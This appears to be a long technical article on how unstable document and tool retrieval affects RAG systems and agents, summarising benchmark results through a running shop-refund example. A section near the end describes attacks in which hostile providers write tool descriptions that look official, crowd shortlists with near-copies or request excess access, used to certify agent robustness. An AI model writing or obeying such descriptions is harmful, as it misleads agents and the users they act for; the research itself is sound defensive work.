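| MuSiQue | 51.8% | 30.3% | 42% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (several facts) | 34.5% | 23.6% | 32% |
| NQ (long answers) | 46.8% | 31.8% | 32% |
| ELI5 (long explanations) | 37.2% | 25.8% | 31% |
| HotpotQA | 37.5% | 28.1% | 25% |

Holding the passages constant removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement. The rest came from the model's reaction to the wording or from errors by the judge, so even a perfectly stable retriever would not have made this system consistent.

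The retriever's part was larger when the passages differed more. The average Jaccard similarity between result lists ranged from 0.27 to 0.52, which for lists of five means roughly two to three and a half shared passages. On NQ, the researchers grouped the questions by this similarity:

| Jaccard similarity of the passages | Share of questions | Agreement, own passages | Agreement, same passages | Gap |
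|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 31% | 41.5% | 67.0% | 25.5 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 45% | 54.0% | 68.4% | 14.4 points |
| Above 0.5 | 24% | 64.9% | 69.2% | 4.3 points |

When the passages stayed the same, answers agreed about as often for questions with unstable search results as for questions with stable ones, so the first group was not simply harder to answer consistently. This is good evidence that the change in passages caused the extra disagreement.

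The relative influence of the retriever and the model also depends on the subject and the type of rewording. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 12 fixed pipelines that combined four retrievers with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They rewrote questions to be more formal, more ambiguous or padded with unnecessary detail, and added typos to 10% or 25% of the words. They also tested the models with no documents and with only correct documents.

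On NQ, average answer quality rose and fell with the retriever's success. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, padding and ambiguity made answers considerably worse even when a dense retriever's results barely worsened. They also hurt when the model received only correct documents, so the model itself was sensitive to them. Typos, by contrast, hurt badly when the model had no documents, but models mostly recovered when they had the right text.

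Correlations for individual questions show the same split, though weakly. For one pipeline on NQ, the correlation between changes in retrieval and changes in the final answer ranged from 0.27 to 0.40 across the five types of rewording. On BioASQ, it was 0.21 to 0.23 for typos and at most 0.15 for the other three types. Even a correlation of 0.40 explains only 16% of the variation, so a fall in retrieval quality poorly predicts whether a particular answer will get worse.

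### Training a model to give consistent answers

The paraphrase study also proposes a remedy called Con-RAG, which trains the answering model but not the retriever. The model writes four answers to each of six paraphrases, each with its own retrieved passages. Every answer earns a reward for sharing words with answers to the other paraphrases. To save time, training compares each answer with only three others. For questions with short reference answers, a second reward encourages correctness.

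| Questions | Agreement before | Agreement after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% | 91.3% | 56% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 62.5% | 73.6% | 37% | 45% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5% | 77.8% | 28% | 39% |
| MuSiQue | 48.2% | 72.3% | 8% | 23% |
| ELI5 | 62.8% | 72.7% | 74% | 78% |
| NQ | 53.2% | 59.3% | 61% | 59% |

Accuracy means exact match in the first four rows and grading by a language model in the last two. The gains in exact match come partly from better answer formatting. On TriviaQA, the share of answers that contained the reference answer rose by 9 points, while exact match rose by 21.

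The training made answers more consistent on every dataset, but it did not always make the model less sensitive to changed passages. On TriviaQA, giving each paraphrase its own passages added 10.7 points of disagreement compared with fixed passages before training, and 1.7 points after. But the added disagreement grew from 9.4 to 14.6 points on HotpotQA and from 10.9 to 17.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Much of the improvement on those two datasets came from the model answering more consistently when only the question's wording changed.

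A reward for agreement can also teach a model to repeat the same wrong answer. For ELI5 and NQ, where no correctness reward was available, the researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but accuracy on NQ still fell slightly.

### The same passages in a different order

A search can return exactly the same passages and still change the answer by ranking them differently. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, tested this on 1,000 NQ questions with five passages each. They fixed the position of a passage containing the answer and reordered the other four. Generation was close to deterministic, so random sampling could explain little of the variation. The table gives the rate at which reordering produced a wrong answer, for ordinary RAG and for two training methods:

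| Position of the passage with the answer | Ordinary RAG | Pos2Distill | Stable-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50.8% | 29.5% | 28.3% |
| Second | 71.4% | 55.8% | 54.7% |
| Third | 81.9% | 69.4% | 67.3% |
| Fourth | 85.5% | 72.8% | 72.6% |
| Fifth | 84.4% | 73.2% | 73.0% |

The model was least likely to overlook the decisive passage when it came first, though even then the order of the other passages mattered. This adds a second risk when a collection grows, because new articles may leave the 14-day rule in the top four but push it from first place to fourth, where the model is more likely to overlook it.

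These rates don't mean that an ordinary reshuffle spoils half or more of the answers, and they overstate the effect of order if they include questions that the model gets wrong in every order. In a separate test, random shuffling lowered the average accuracy of seven trained or adjusted versions of Llama 3 8B by only 0.3 to 5.7 points, depending on the version and dataset. As with paraphrases, though, some answers could have become correct while others became wrong, and those changes would offset each other in the average.

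Stable-RAG's training starts by running the model on all 120 possible orders of five passages. For each order, it takes the vector of the model's internal activations just before the model answers. It then groups similar vectors and generates one answer per group, which takes less computation than generating all 120. If some orders give a right answer and others a wrong one, training raises the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one. If the model is always wrong, training favors the correct answer when the passages contain it and "I don't know" when they don't.

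Across three datasets and two retrievers, the share of answers containing the reference rose from 45.7% to 52.3% with Llama 3 8B and from 48.1% to 50.3% with Qwen3 8B. With Llama, ordinary preference training without the comparison of orders already achieved part of the gain, so better handling of order does not explain all of it. Adding the comparison improved five of six results by 1 to 4 points and lowered the sixth by about 1 point.

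In stability alone, the method had only a small advantage over Pos2Distill, an earlier method that trains a model to use information equally well wherever it appears. Both reduced the wrong answers caused by reordering, but most of these errors remained when the decisive passage was third or lower. Larger Qwen3 models were less sensitive to order than smaller ones, but all were affected.

Retrieving more passages can also make answers less accurate. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026), when the number of passages rose from three to five, the answer appeared in the model's input more often (79.6% of the time instead of 74.9%), but exact match fell from 48.1% to 36.7%. The test used a small, old model with a limit of 512 tokens. The average input was close to that limit, so the software may have cut off some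 of the evidence.

### When wrong evidence is worse than none

A rival passage can do more harm than a missing one. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, compared agents that differed only in what their search tool returned. The instructions, tools and limit of eight steps stayed the same. One version of the tool returned correct evidence, another returned no evidence, and a third always returned the wrong paragraphs. The scores on HotpotQA are F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference on a scale of 100:

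| Model | No evidence | Correct evidence | Wrong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.7 | 65.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.3 | 44.8 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.9 | 39.1 | 0.1 |

GPT-4o could answer many of these questions from memory, but it lost nearly all of that ability when its searches returned the wrong text. Prior knowledge therefore offers limited protection against consistently wrong evidence.

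A stronger retriever did not make wrong evidence less harmful. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5 a search tool that returned the correct supporting pages, its score with correct evidence rose to 54.9, but its scores with no evidence and wrong evidence stayed almost the same, at 22.6 and 4.8. A weak retriever therefore did not cause the gap between those last two scores. A better retriever would still help in practice if it returned wrong pages less often.

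Some of the agents may have run out of steps rather than believed the wrong text. With wrong evidence, GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its eight steps, so many runs probably ended without a proper answer. On FEVER, a test of whether evidence supports a claim, Llama 3.1's accuracy fell to 3.1%, far below random guessing among three labels. An unfinished run scores as badly as a wrong answer, but with a refund agent, only the wrong answer sends a payment.

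The setup is also much harsher than ordinary retrieval instability, where wrong results usually appear only some of the time. Two further tests with Qwen2.5 are closer to ordinary conditions. When every search returned only plausible but unhelpful pages about the same question, the score was 9.5, still well below the 22.3 with no evidence. When only the first search returned such a page and later searches worked normally, the score recovered to 39.1. One bad result did limited damage as long as the agent could still find the right evidence.

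Warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable helped only modestly. The researchers also tried accepting a result only if repeated queries returned similar text. This helped Qwen2.5 but hurt Llama 3.1, because an agent that rejects its evidence has to rely on its own knowledge, and Llama 3.1 had little of it. Similarly, a refund agent that rejects a doubtful refund rule can't supply the right one from its own knowledge, so it has to search again or pass the case to a person.

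## How search instability affects which tools an agent can use

The refund agent has needed only two tools so far, and the model's input has always included descriptions of both. Other agents have access to hundreds or thousands of tools, partly because of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic that lets any provider offer tools through a server that agents can connect to. Descriptions of all these tools may not fit into the model's input, so many systems use tool retrieval, in which software searches a library of tool descriptions and gives the model only the best matches.

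### From a tool library to a call

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, by Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), describes two stages. First, the retriever puts the top-k tools on a shortlist. The model then reads their names, descriptions and required inputs and picks one. The probability of using the right tool is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{right tool used})=P(\text{on the shortlist})\times P(\text{chosen, if on the shortlist})$$

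If the retriever finds the right tool 80% of the time and the model then picks it 90% of those times, the agent succeeds 72% of the time. A perfect model would raise this only to 80%. A model that lacks a document may still know the answer from training, but it cannot call a tool that isn't on its shortlist.

Suppose the shop's library has six tools and the agent sees three. A customer has returned an order and wants the money back, so the agent searches for "refund customer payment returned order". A very simple retriever counts how many of these five words each description contains:

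| Tool | Description | Matches before the edit | Matches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | "Refund a customer's payment" (later "Reverse a customer's charge") | 3 | 1 |
| Payment status | "Check a customer's payment for an order" | 3 | 3 |
| Store credit | "Give a customer credit for a returned order" | 3 | 3 |
| Return labels | "Print a label for a returned order" | 2 | 2 |
| Order search | "Find an order by its number" | 1 | 1 |
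| Address change | "Update a customer's address" | 1 | 1 |

Someone in accounting then changes the first description to "Reverse a customer's charge". The new text is accurate and the tool still works, but its score falls from 3 to 1, and the return-label tool replaces it on the shortlist. The agent can no longer refund the customer. It might say that refunds are unavailable, or it might give store credit, which would look in the logs like a normal call to a working tool.

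### How much the shortlist depends on wording

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *TRAJECT-Bench*, measured tool retrieval with 1,228 working tools from ten fields, such as travel and finance. Many of their tasks come in two wordings that require exactly the same tools. The direct wording might ask the agent to sort hotels by review score, while the indirect one asks for hotels with a "good record". The retrieval rate is the share of the required tools that appear among the 20 retrieved. The ranges below cover three retrievers:

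| Tools searched | Direct wording | Indirect wording |
|---|---|---|
| Only those from the right field | 91–95% | about 58% |
| The whole library | 84–88% | 46–48% |

Both wordings need the same tools, so this large effect on tool retrieval comes from the change in wording. Of the three retrievers, the one built specifically for tools did best on direct wordings but had no advantage on indirect ones.

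The missing tools nearly eliminated fully correct runs. Claude 4 called exactly the required set of tools for 44.5% of the indirect requests when it was given every tool in the right field, but for only about 3% when it was given just 20 retrieved tools. Most tasks require between three and ten tools, and a single missing one makes an exact match impossible. If each tool independently had a 58% chance of being retrieved, a five-tool task would have all its tools only 6.6% of the time.

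Apart from retrieval problems, Claude 4 has trouble working out what an indirect request calls for. Even with every tool in the field visible, its exact matches fell from 84.6% on direct requests to 44.5% on indirect ones.

Changes to tool descriptions can alter the shortlist even if the request stays the same. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyAct*, damaged the descriptions, but not the names, of 109 tools for six desktop applications and ran 18 queries before and after. When they deleted 30% of the description words, a dense retriever's top-ten lists had an average overlap of 0.75 with the originals. When they swapped about 30% of the descriptions between tools, the overlap was 0.58. A word-matching retriever was more fragile, with an overlap of 0.59 after only 20% of the words were deleted.

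These overlap figures are Jaccard similarities, which are lower than the share of tools retained. For two lists of ten, a Jaccard similarity of 0.75 means the lists have about 8.6 tools in common, and 0.58 means about 7.3.

Xu and colleagues also report that, however badly they damaged the descriptions, the top ten results for all 18 queries included at least one tool from the right application. That tool may not be the one the agent needs, since a tool that freezes a spreadsheet's columns cannot export the spreadsheet. The standard is also easy for a single query to meet by chance. With 109 tools and six applications, an average application has about 18 tools, and ten tools drawn at random would include at least one of them 85% of the time.

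### When an agent's own history changes the ranking

Tool retrieval can also change when nobody has edited a description or reworded a request. AnyAct records whether each tool call succeeds and multiplies the tool's search score by a reliability factor r. With the default settings, a tool keeps its full score if at least 40% of its recent calls succeeded. Below that, the factor depends on the success rate R:

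$$r=1-0.8\cdot\frac{0.4-R}{0.4}$$

A tool that succeeds 20% of the time keeps 60% of its score, and one that always fails keeps 20%. Several failures in a row lower this share further, but never below 20%.

In Xu and colleagues' example, a web search tool ranked first for a request about AI news. It had failed in all 38 recorded calls because its provider limited the number of requests. For a similar request later, these failures moved it from rank 1 to 18, outside the top 15 shown to the model. The agent used several news tools instead and completed the task without a failed call.

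On average, this kind of learning helped a lot. In a test with 95 tasks and 527 tools, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate from 75.3% to 93.6% and DeepSeek-V3's from 58.1% to 85.0%. But with three of the four models tested, the agent failed some tasks it had previously solved. Xu and colleagues think this probably happened because the system demoted unreliable tools that had no substitute.

Such a demotion may be hard to reverse. A tool can regain its score only through successful calls, and the model cannot call it while it is off the shortlist. If the shop's payment provider had an outage, the refund tool could drop out of the results and stay out after the provider recovered, unless another query returned it. Two copies of the same agent with different histories could also get different tools for the same request.

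### Missing, wrongly chosen or wrongly called

An agent can fail a task because the right tool was missing from the shortlist, because the model chose another tool, or because it called the right tool incorrectly. The failure alone does not show which of these happened. A tester can separate these faults by giving the model the right tools, much as a fixed-evidence test gives it the right text.

Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani (2026), in *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively*, compared three settings on 75 retail tasks from the PlanBench-XL benchmark, each requiring at least five chained tool calls. In the first, the model saw only useful tools. In the second, it also saw three faulty or misleading variants of each. In the third, it had to find its tools in a library of 1,897 using MCP-Zero, an existing method in which the agent requests tools as it needs them.

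| Tools the model sees | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only useful tools | 76.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Useful tools and faulty variants | 48.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Tools it finds itself | 18.7% | 37.3% | 32.0% |

The faulty variants lowered Gemini's and GLM's scores by only 4 to 8 points, while having to find the tools lowered them by about 60 more. For GPT-6 Luna, each of these changes lowered the score by nearly 30 points. Some of the drop from having to find the tools may come from the irrelevant tools that a search also returns. But missing tools are clearly a major cause, because no method solved more than 12% of the tasks for which a complete set of tools never appeared.

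An agent's claim that it lacks a suitable tool is not reliable evidence that the tool is missing. GPT-6 Luna failed 18 tasks even when it saw only useful tools, and in 15 of them it wrongly concluded that no available tool could complete the task.

Benchmarks of tool robustness mostly study what happens once the right tool is in view. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested 21 models on 199 tasks and 22 kinds of disturbance, most of them modelled on bugs that developers had reported:

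| Disturbance | Typical drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Typos or paraphrases in the request or the descriptions | under 5 points |
| Extra tools with the same name or a similar function | 10–20 points |
| Misleading names or descriptions | about 40 points |
| An error after the first call, such as a timeout | about 30 points |

The small effect of paraphrases means that a model can usually recognize the right tool under another wording if it is given that tool. The retriever may still leave the tool off the shortlist, and a developer who tests rewordings with every tool loaded will not see this problem. The paraphrased requests were also fairly explicit, unlike the indirect requests in TRAJECT-Bench.

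The misleading metadata mainly caused models to choose the wrong tool. They often picked one whose name suggested that it was cheap or fast, even though its description listed a higher cost. Other cases introduced an error after the first call to test whether the model would try again. One 3-billion-parameter model failed 808 of these cases. It made a wrong call in 53% of these failures and gave up without another call in the rest.

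Larger models were not consistently better at handling misleading metadata or tool errors. Training on disturbed examples helped more. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it reduced the drop caused by misleading metadata from 45 to 33 points and the drop caused by tool errors from 32 to 23 points, although the training examples contained no tool errors.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) traces each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. If a model picks the wrong tool and then fills in inputs for it, the failure is attributed to the choice of tool, even though it shows up as a wrong input. Overall, the seven models tested were weakest at handling incomplete or misleading tool output. This benchmark also gives the model its candidate tools, so a developer who adopts the method for a large tool library needs to check first whether the right tool was on the shortlist.

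### Searching for tools more than once

An agent that searches for tools only once, at the start, has to anticipate every tool the task will need. He and colleagues compared this with searching again before each step. On indirect requests, searching again raised Claude 4's exact matches from 3.1% to 47.2%, slightly above the 46.3% it achieved when given every tool in the right field. The older Claude 3.7 improved from 9.3% to 29.6%. When an agent searches again, it can use what it has learned since the start, and it has more chances to find a missing tool.

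*Beyond Single-Shot* (Fang and Glass, 2026) presents ToolQP, a small model that splits a request into subtasks and writes search queries for each. It reads the results of one query before writing the next. It then merges the result lists by giving each tool its best rank from any list, so a tool needed for only one subtask is not ranked lower for matching fewer queries.

In one example, the request is "modify password". The tool that changes passwords requires a login token, which comes from another tool that the user never mentioned. Searches based on the request alone found the first tool but not the second, while ToolQP found both.

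On a benchmark with about 44,000 tools, ToolQP raised the share of requests with all required tools in the top ten results from 47.8% to 59.9% on the kinds of data it was trained on. On other data, the share rose from 27.0% to 35.8%, so nearly two thirds of those requests were still missing at least one required tool. In two tests of complete tasks, an agent's success rate rose from 51.9% to 60.2% and from 40.3% to 48.3%.

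A ToolQP variant that also learned the format of the tool descriptions did better on familiar data but failed to generalize. Its nDCG@10 on familiar data was 63.1, compared with 53.9 for standard ToolQP and 43.3 for the original retriever. On unfamiliar data, it scored 26.1, below the original retriever's 29.8. The variant might help a team with a stable tool library, but it could perform worse than the original retriever if providers change how they write their descriptions.

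**Searching with an invented description.** Users describe their goals, but tool descriptions list functions, so *FitText* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the agent describe a hypothetical tool that would help and search with that description. Given the request "my flight was cancelled, help me get a refund", the agent might describe a tool that looks up a flight's status.

The full version of FitText starts with five such descriptions. It scores each one mostly by its similarity to the closest real tool, with a smaller weight on the average similarity of the top three. It keeps the best descriptions, combines or alters them, and revises them after looking at the tools they retrieved, for up to three rounds. A penalty discourages it from repeating earlier searches. The table shows success rates on 765 tasks with a library of 16,464 tools:

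| Search method | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma4-31B | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request, once | 25.9% | 51.6% | 57.6% |
| One invented description | 33.5% | 57.7% | 62.1% |
| Full FitText | 41.9% | 70.2% | 84.3% |

All three models improved because they were more likely to recover from a wrong first choice. The share of tasks that started with a wrong tool hardly changed. On one group of difficult tasks, the right tool was available after a wrong first choice about 7% of the time with a single search, compared with 83% with full FitText. On another group, the figure rose from about 23% to 65%. Part of the increase comes from the larger number of searches, since a tool counted as available if it appeared in any of the top-five lists.

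Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that FitText can give a high score to a description that closely matches the wrong tool. For example, a description of a store credit tool would closely match the shop's real store credit tool and score highly, even if the customer wanted money.

The method did much worse in an independent test by Mazhar and colleagues, who rebuilt it in a simpler form that revises one description at a time. On PlanBench-XL, this version solved 2.7% of tasks with GPT-6 Luna, 10.7% with Gemini and 12.0% with GLM, well below MCP-Zero in each case. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that uses real servers, it scored 24.7% with GPT-6 Luna, about half the score of a single search for 50 tools (48.3%), but with Gemini it beat the single search by 14 points.

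The search budget probably explains some of the failures on PlanBench-XL. Each description used four searches and each task allowed 20, so the budget covered only five descriptions in tasks that needed at least five tool calls. The rebuilt version used up its budget in most of these runs. The result is therefore evidence against this version under a tight budget, not against the full method, although agents in real use also have budgets.

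**Returning tools the agent has not seen.** Mazhar and colleagues' method, BRIA, has the agent describe each missing capability by its goal, available inputs, required output and field. If the agent repeats a query, the system leaves out the tools the agent already has and returns the next best ones. In the shop's library, a second identical search after the edit would return the three remaining tools, including the one for refunds. This protects against small changes in rank as long as the agent notices that something is missing and searches again, which it won't do if it settles for store credit instead of a refund.

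This comparison used only one model, GPT-6 Luna. BRIA solved 22.7% of the 75 PlanBench-XL tasks with this feature and 16.0% without it, a difference of five tasks. On MCP-Atlas, the score rose from 60.5% to 62.4%. Both gains are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

BRIA also tests competing tools in separate branches, so that failed attempts do not clutter the main agent's input. The complete method compares with MCP-Zero as follows:

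| Benchmark | Method | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench-XL | MCP-Zero | 18.7% | 37.3% | 32.0% |
| PlanBench-XL | BRIA | 22.7% | 37.3% | 38.7% |
| MCP-Atlas | MCP-Zero | 60.5% | 75.4% | 78.7% |
| MCP-Atlas | BRIA | 62.4% | 89.8% | 81.5% |

BRIA did not improve Gemini's results on PlanBench-XL, though it used less than half as much input text as MCP-Zero. Across all 327 tasks, BRIA found 57% of the useful tools, compared with 44% for MCP-Zero, but it found a complete set for only 83 tasks, compared with 68 for MCP-Zero. Gemini and GLM still did better when the tools were supplied, reaching 92–100%, which shows how much tool retrieval could improve.

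ToolQP, FitText and BRIA can make an agent more accurate without making it more consistent, because their extra queries can differ between runs. Designers can avoid this problem for a few essential tools by keeping them loaded at all times. Some agents have to discover tools by reading documentation, so ordinary document search becomes part of tool retrieval.

### Descriptions written to win the ranking

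In an open library, outside providers write the tool descriptions, and some may write them to attract calls rather than to inform. Yeon and colleagues developed LLMCert-T to measure how badly this can affect an agent. It produces a statistical certificate, which is an upper bound on how often the agent chooses acceptable tools. A low bound shows that the agent is fragile, but an agent with a high bound may still be unsafe.

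In the main test, the library held 300 ordinary tools and the model saw ten at a time. In each of ten rounds, a language model wrote five new tools, taking into account what the agent had chosen in the previous round. The new tools replaced those from the round before. A trial succeeded only if the agent chose an acceptable tool in all ten rounds. With s successes in n trials, the upper bound p solves

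$$\sum_{j=0}^{s}\binom{n}{j}p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j}=0.05$$

If the true success rate were p, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing s successes or fewer. About 180 successes in 1,000 trials, for example, give a bound of 0.20. These are the bounds for the model Llama 3.1 8B:

| What the added tools do | Upper bound after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Look official but do not do the job | 0.20 |
| Crowd the shortlist with near-copies | 0.20 |
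| Ask for more access than the user has | 0.65 |
| Discourage the model from acting | 0.73 |
| Do a related but different job | 0.75 |

Without added tools, the lower bounds on accuracy for the four models tested were between 0.69 and 0.75. These are far above 0.20, but they measure a single choice, while the 0.20 figure requires ten choices to all be right. A model that was right 84% of the time, independently in each round, would get through ten rounds about 18% of the time. In a single round, which is a fairer comparison, the bound fell from 0.81 without added tools to 0.50 with official-looking ones and 0.55 with near-copies, which is still a large effect.

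The bounds also assume that the trials are independent and that the added tools come from the specified process. A stronger attacker could lower the success rate, and a library with few hostile providers would give better results. A language model helped judge which choices were acceptable, and it agreed with people in 93% of the 200 cases they checked. The four models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current models.

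Near-copies worked partly by pushing the right tool off the shortlist, which happened in 21% of trials after one round and 89% within ten rounds. Five added tools can lower an existing tool by at most five places, so a tool that starts in the top five of a ten-tool shortlist should stay on it. The 89% figure therefore suggests that the right tools usually started in sixth place or lower.

Yeon and colleagues put a correct tool back on the shortlist whenever it had none, to separate the effect of missing tools from that of wrong choices. Against official-looking tools, this raised the bound from 0.20 to 0.43. In more than half of the trials, the model still chose an unsuitable tool at least once even though a correct one was on the shortlist, so better retrieval would solve only part of the problem.

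Five existing defenses gave only limited protection. Removing near-duplicates before the search raised the bound from 0.20 to 0.45 against near-copies, but only to 0.22 against official-looking tools. Training the model to resist instructions hidden in outside text worked best against official-looking tools, raising the bound to 0.30.

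## How differences carry through many steps into actions

An agent that searches many times bases each new query partly on earlier results. One changed result can therefore change the rest of the run, and the agent may issue a refund or cancel a card before it finds the right document. A later search can prevent the mistake if it finds that document before the agent acts.

### How an early difference grows or fades

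Suppose the customer mentions that the kettle was a gift. In one run, the refund agent's first search returns the 14-day rule, and the agent soon has its answer. In another, the top results are about gift receipts, so the agent searches for "gift receipt refund" and then "exchange gift without receipt". Each query makes sense given the previous results, but none brings the agent closer to the rule it needs.

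*RE-Searcher* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which an agent received the same question twice and chose two different but sensible sets of keywords. One set turned up the word "plankton", which led the agent to the answer in its second search. The other set turned up nothing useful, even after the agent refined it. Such splits are common. In the Adobe logs that Gupta and colleagues examined, 43.9% of the pairs with different answers first diverged in their search behavior.

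A simple model shows when early differences last. Call a run "on track" if the agent has the right evidence or is heading towards it. At each step, a run on track goes astray with probability a, and a run that has gone astray recovers with probability r. If every run starts on track, the share on track after n steps is

$$P_n=\frac{r}{a+r}+\frac{a}{a+r}\,(1-a-r)^n$$

With a at 5%, the result depends heavily on r:

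| Chance of recovering at each step | On track after 10 steps | On track in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 5% | 67% | 50% |
| 20% | 81% | 80% |
| 45% | 90% | 90% |

A real agent's recovery rate depends on what went wrong. An agent can easily spot a page about the wrong product, but an outdated refund rule is harder to notice because it looks like what the agent was searching for. The test of Qwen2.5 with misleading pages is consistent with this, since the model mostly recovered when only its first search went wrong but not when every search did.

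Recovering from an error helps less once the agent has acted on it. An agent that recovers before the end of a run can still give the right final answer, but that doesn't undo a payment it has already made. If each of ten steps includes an irreversible action and has a 5% chance of going astray, the chance that all ten actions are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, however quickly the agent recovers.

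Further searches can also disrupt a run that is going well. In 89.8% of the Adobe runs that found the correct page, the agent kept searching. Those searches may confirm what the page says or return another page that contradicts it.

### When a task needs many documents

A refund depends on one rule, but a task in the banking benchmark from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) requires an average of 18.6 documents. If an agent finds each needed document with probability p, independently of the others, it finds all m of them with probability pᵐ. With p = 0.95 and m = 18.6, that is about 38.5%.

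Now let the agent search once more for whatever is missing, and let s be the chance that this retry finds a given missing document:

$$P(\text{all found})=\bigl(p+(1-p)\,s\bigr)^m$$

| Chance that a retry finds a missing document | Chance of finding all 18.6 |
|---|---|
| No retry | 39% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 95%, as for an independent retry | 95% |

Retries are not independent, because the agent usually keeps the same retriever and much of the same vocabulary. Whatever caused the first query to miss the document may also cause the next one to miss it, whereas a single independent retry would nearly solve the problem. The agent may also not know that anything is missing, and then it does not retry.

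The Adobe hit rates show how strong this dependence can be. On average, the agent missed the correct page for 38.5% of the questions in a run. If every question had that chance of a miss in each run, independently of the other runs, the agent would have missed the page in all ten runs for fewer than one question in 10,000. It did so for 30.6% of them. These were separate runs, whereas an agent retrying within one run can remember its failed queries and try other words. But some documents are clearly hard to find for reasons that repetition does not change.

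Dependence between documents has the opposite effect. If one search tends to return all the documents on a topic together, the chance of finding the complete set is higher than pᵐ. If the agent always finds either all of them or none, that chance is p.

### A bank whose tools are hidden in its documents

τ-Knowledge comes closest to testing the whole path from a search to an action. Its agent works in customer support for a fictional bank with 698 documents, which average 279 tokens and cover 21 product categories. There are 97 tasks, such as disputing a transaction or replacing a card. A language model plays the customer, and a run succeeds only if the bank's database ends in the correct state.

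The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, so the agent must find the right page, unlock the tool named there and call it. The names end in random digits, which makes them practically impossible to guess. If a document search fails, the agent can therefore lack a tool it needs as well as a rule. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls, and the longest requires 33.

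In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card. Given the card's transaction history, the policy for that card requires the agent to cancel it instead. An agent that finds only the page on freezing cards would do what the customer asked and leave the database in the wrong state.

Shi and colleagues also include a longer conversation in which a customer is unsure whether their wallet is lost. The agent freezes two debit cards. When the customer gives up looking, the agent searches again, finds the replacement rules for each account, unfreezes the cards and cancels them. Because freezing a card is reversible, the agent could still follow the rules it found in the second search.

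Other actions are harder to undo. One customer asks the agent to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. But the bank does not open business accounts for customers who have a closed account. Closing the checking account would also leave the customer with only a 12-day-old account, and opening a new savings account requires an account that is at least 14 days old. An agent that starts closing accounts before it finds these rules makes part of the task impossible.

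### How much of the failure comes from search

In March 2026, Shi and colleagues tested agents with several search methods and also with the needed documents placed directly in the model's input. The dense retriever in this table, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, returned ten documents per query. In the terminal setting, the agent searched the documents as files, using ordinary text-search commands.

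| Model | Documents supplied | Dense retrieval | Terminal | Needed documents found, dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 18.3% | 24.7% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3% | 18.6% | 20.6% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.8% | 17.5% | 22.4% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 12.9% | 15.7% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 32.7% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 15.7% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 28% |

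The best agent that had to search solved 25.5% of the tasks, and the best agent that received the documents solved 39.7%. Averaged over the six rows, agents solved 16.5% with dense retrieval and 31.9% with the documents supplied. Having to search therefore nearly halved the success rate. But supplying the right documents eliminated only 18% of failures (15.4 of 83.5 percentage points).

The comparison reflects every difficulty of searching, not just instability. It treats a document the agent never finds the same as one it finds in only some runs. Supplying the documents also keeps out the irrelevant pages that a search returns. Giving the model the whole collection is no substitute for search, since the best score with that approach was only about 12%.

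The last column of the table shows how much retrieval depends on the model doing the searching. With the same retriever, Opus found 57% of the needed documents and GPT-5.2 without reasoning found 28%. More searches did not always find more documents. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning made about 18 searches per task and found 43%, while Opus made about 8. This is consistent with many of the extra searches being correlated retries, although the two models also differ in other ways.

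The compounding model explains why long tasks are fragile, but it cannot predict a success rate. At 57% recall per document, independent searches would find all 18.6 documents about three times in 100,000, yet Opus solved 18.3% of the tasks. The calculation does not account for differences in how many documents tasks need, or for agents' tendency to find related documents together.

Repeated runs make the scores worse. The measure pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs, and the highest pass^4 with search was 13.4%, from GPT-5.2 with high reasoning and the Qwen3 retriever. Shi and colleagues report pass^1 to pass^4 for each setting. Under the usual formula for four runs per task, those four numbers reveal how many of the 97 tasks succeeded never, sometimes or always:

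| Model and documents | Never solved | Solved in 1–3 of 4 runs | Always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Qwen3 retriever | 57 | 27 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2, documents supplied | 50 | 29 | 18 |
| Opus 4.5, Qwen3 retriever | 62 | 27 | 8 |
| Opus 4.5, documents supplied | 43 | 28 | 26 |

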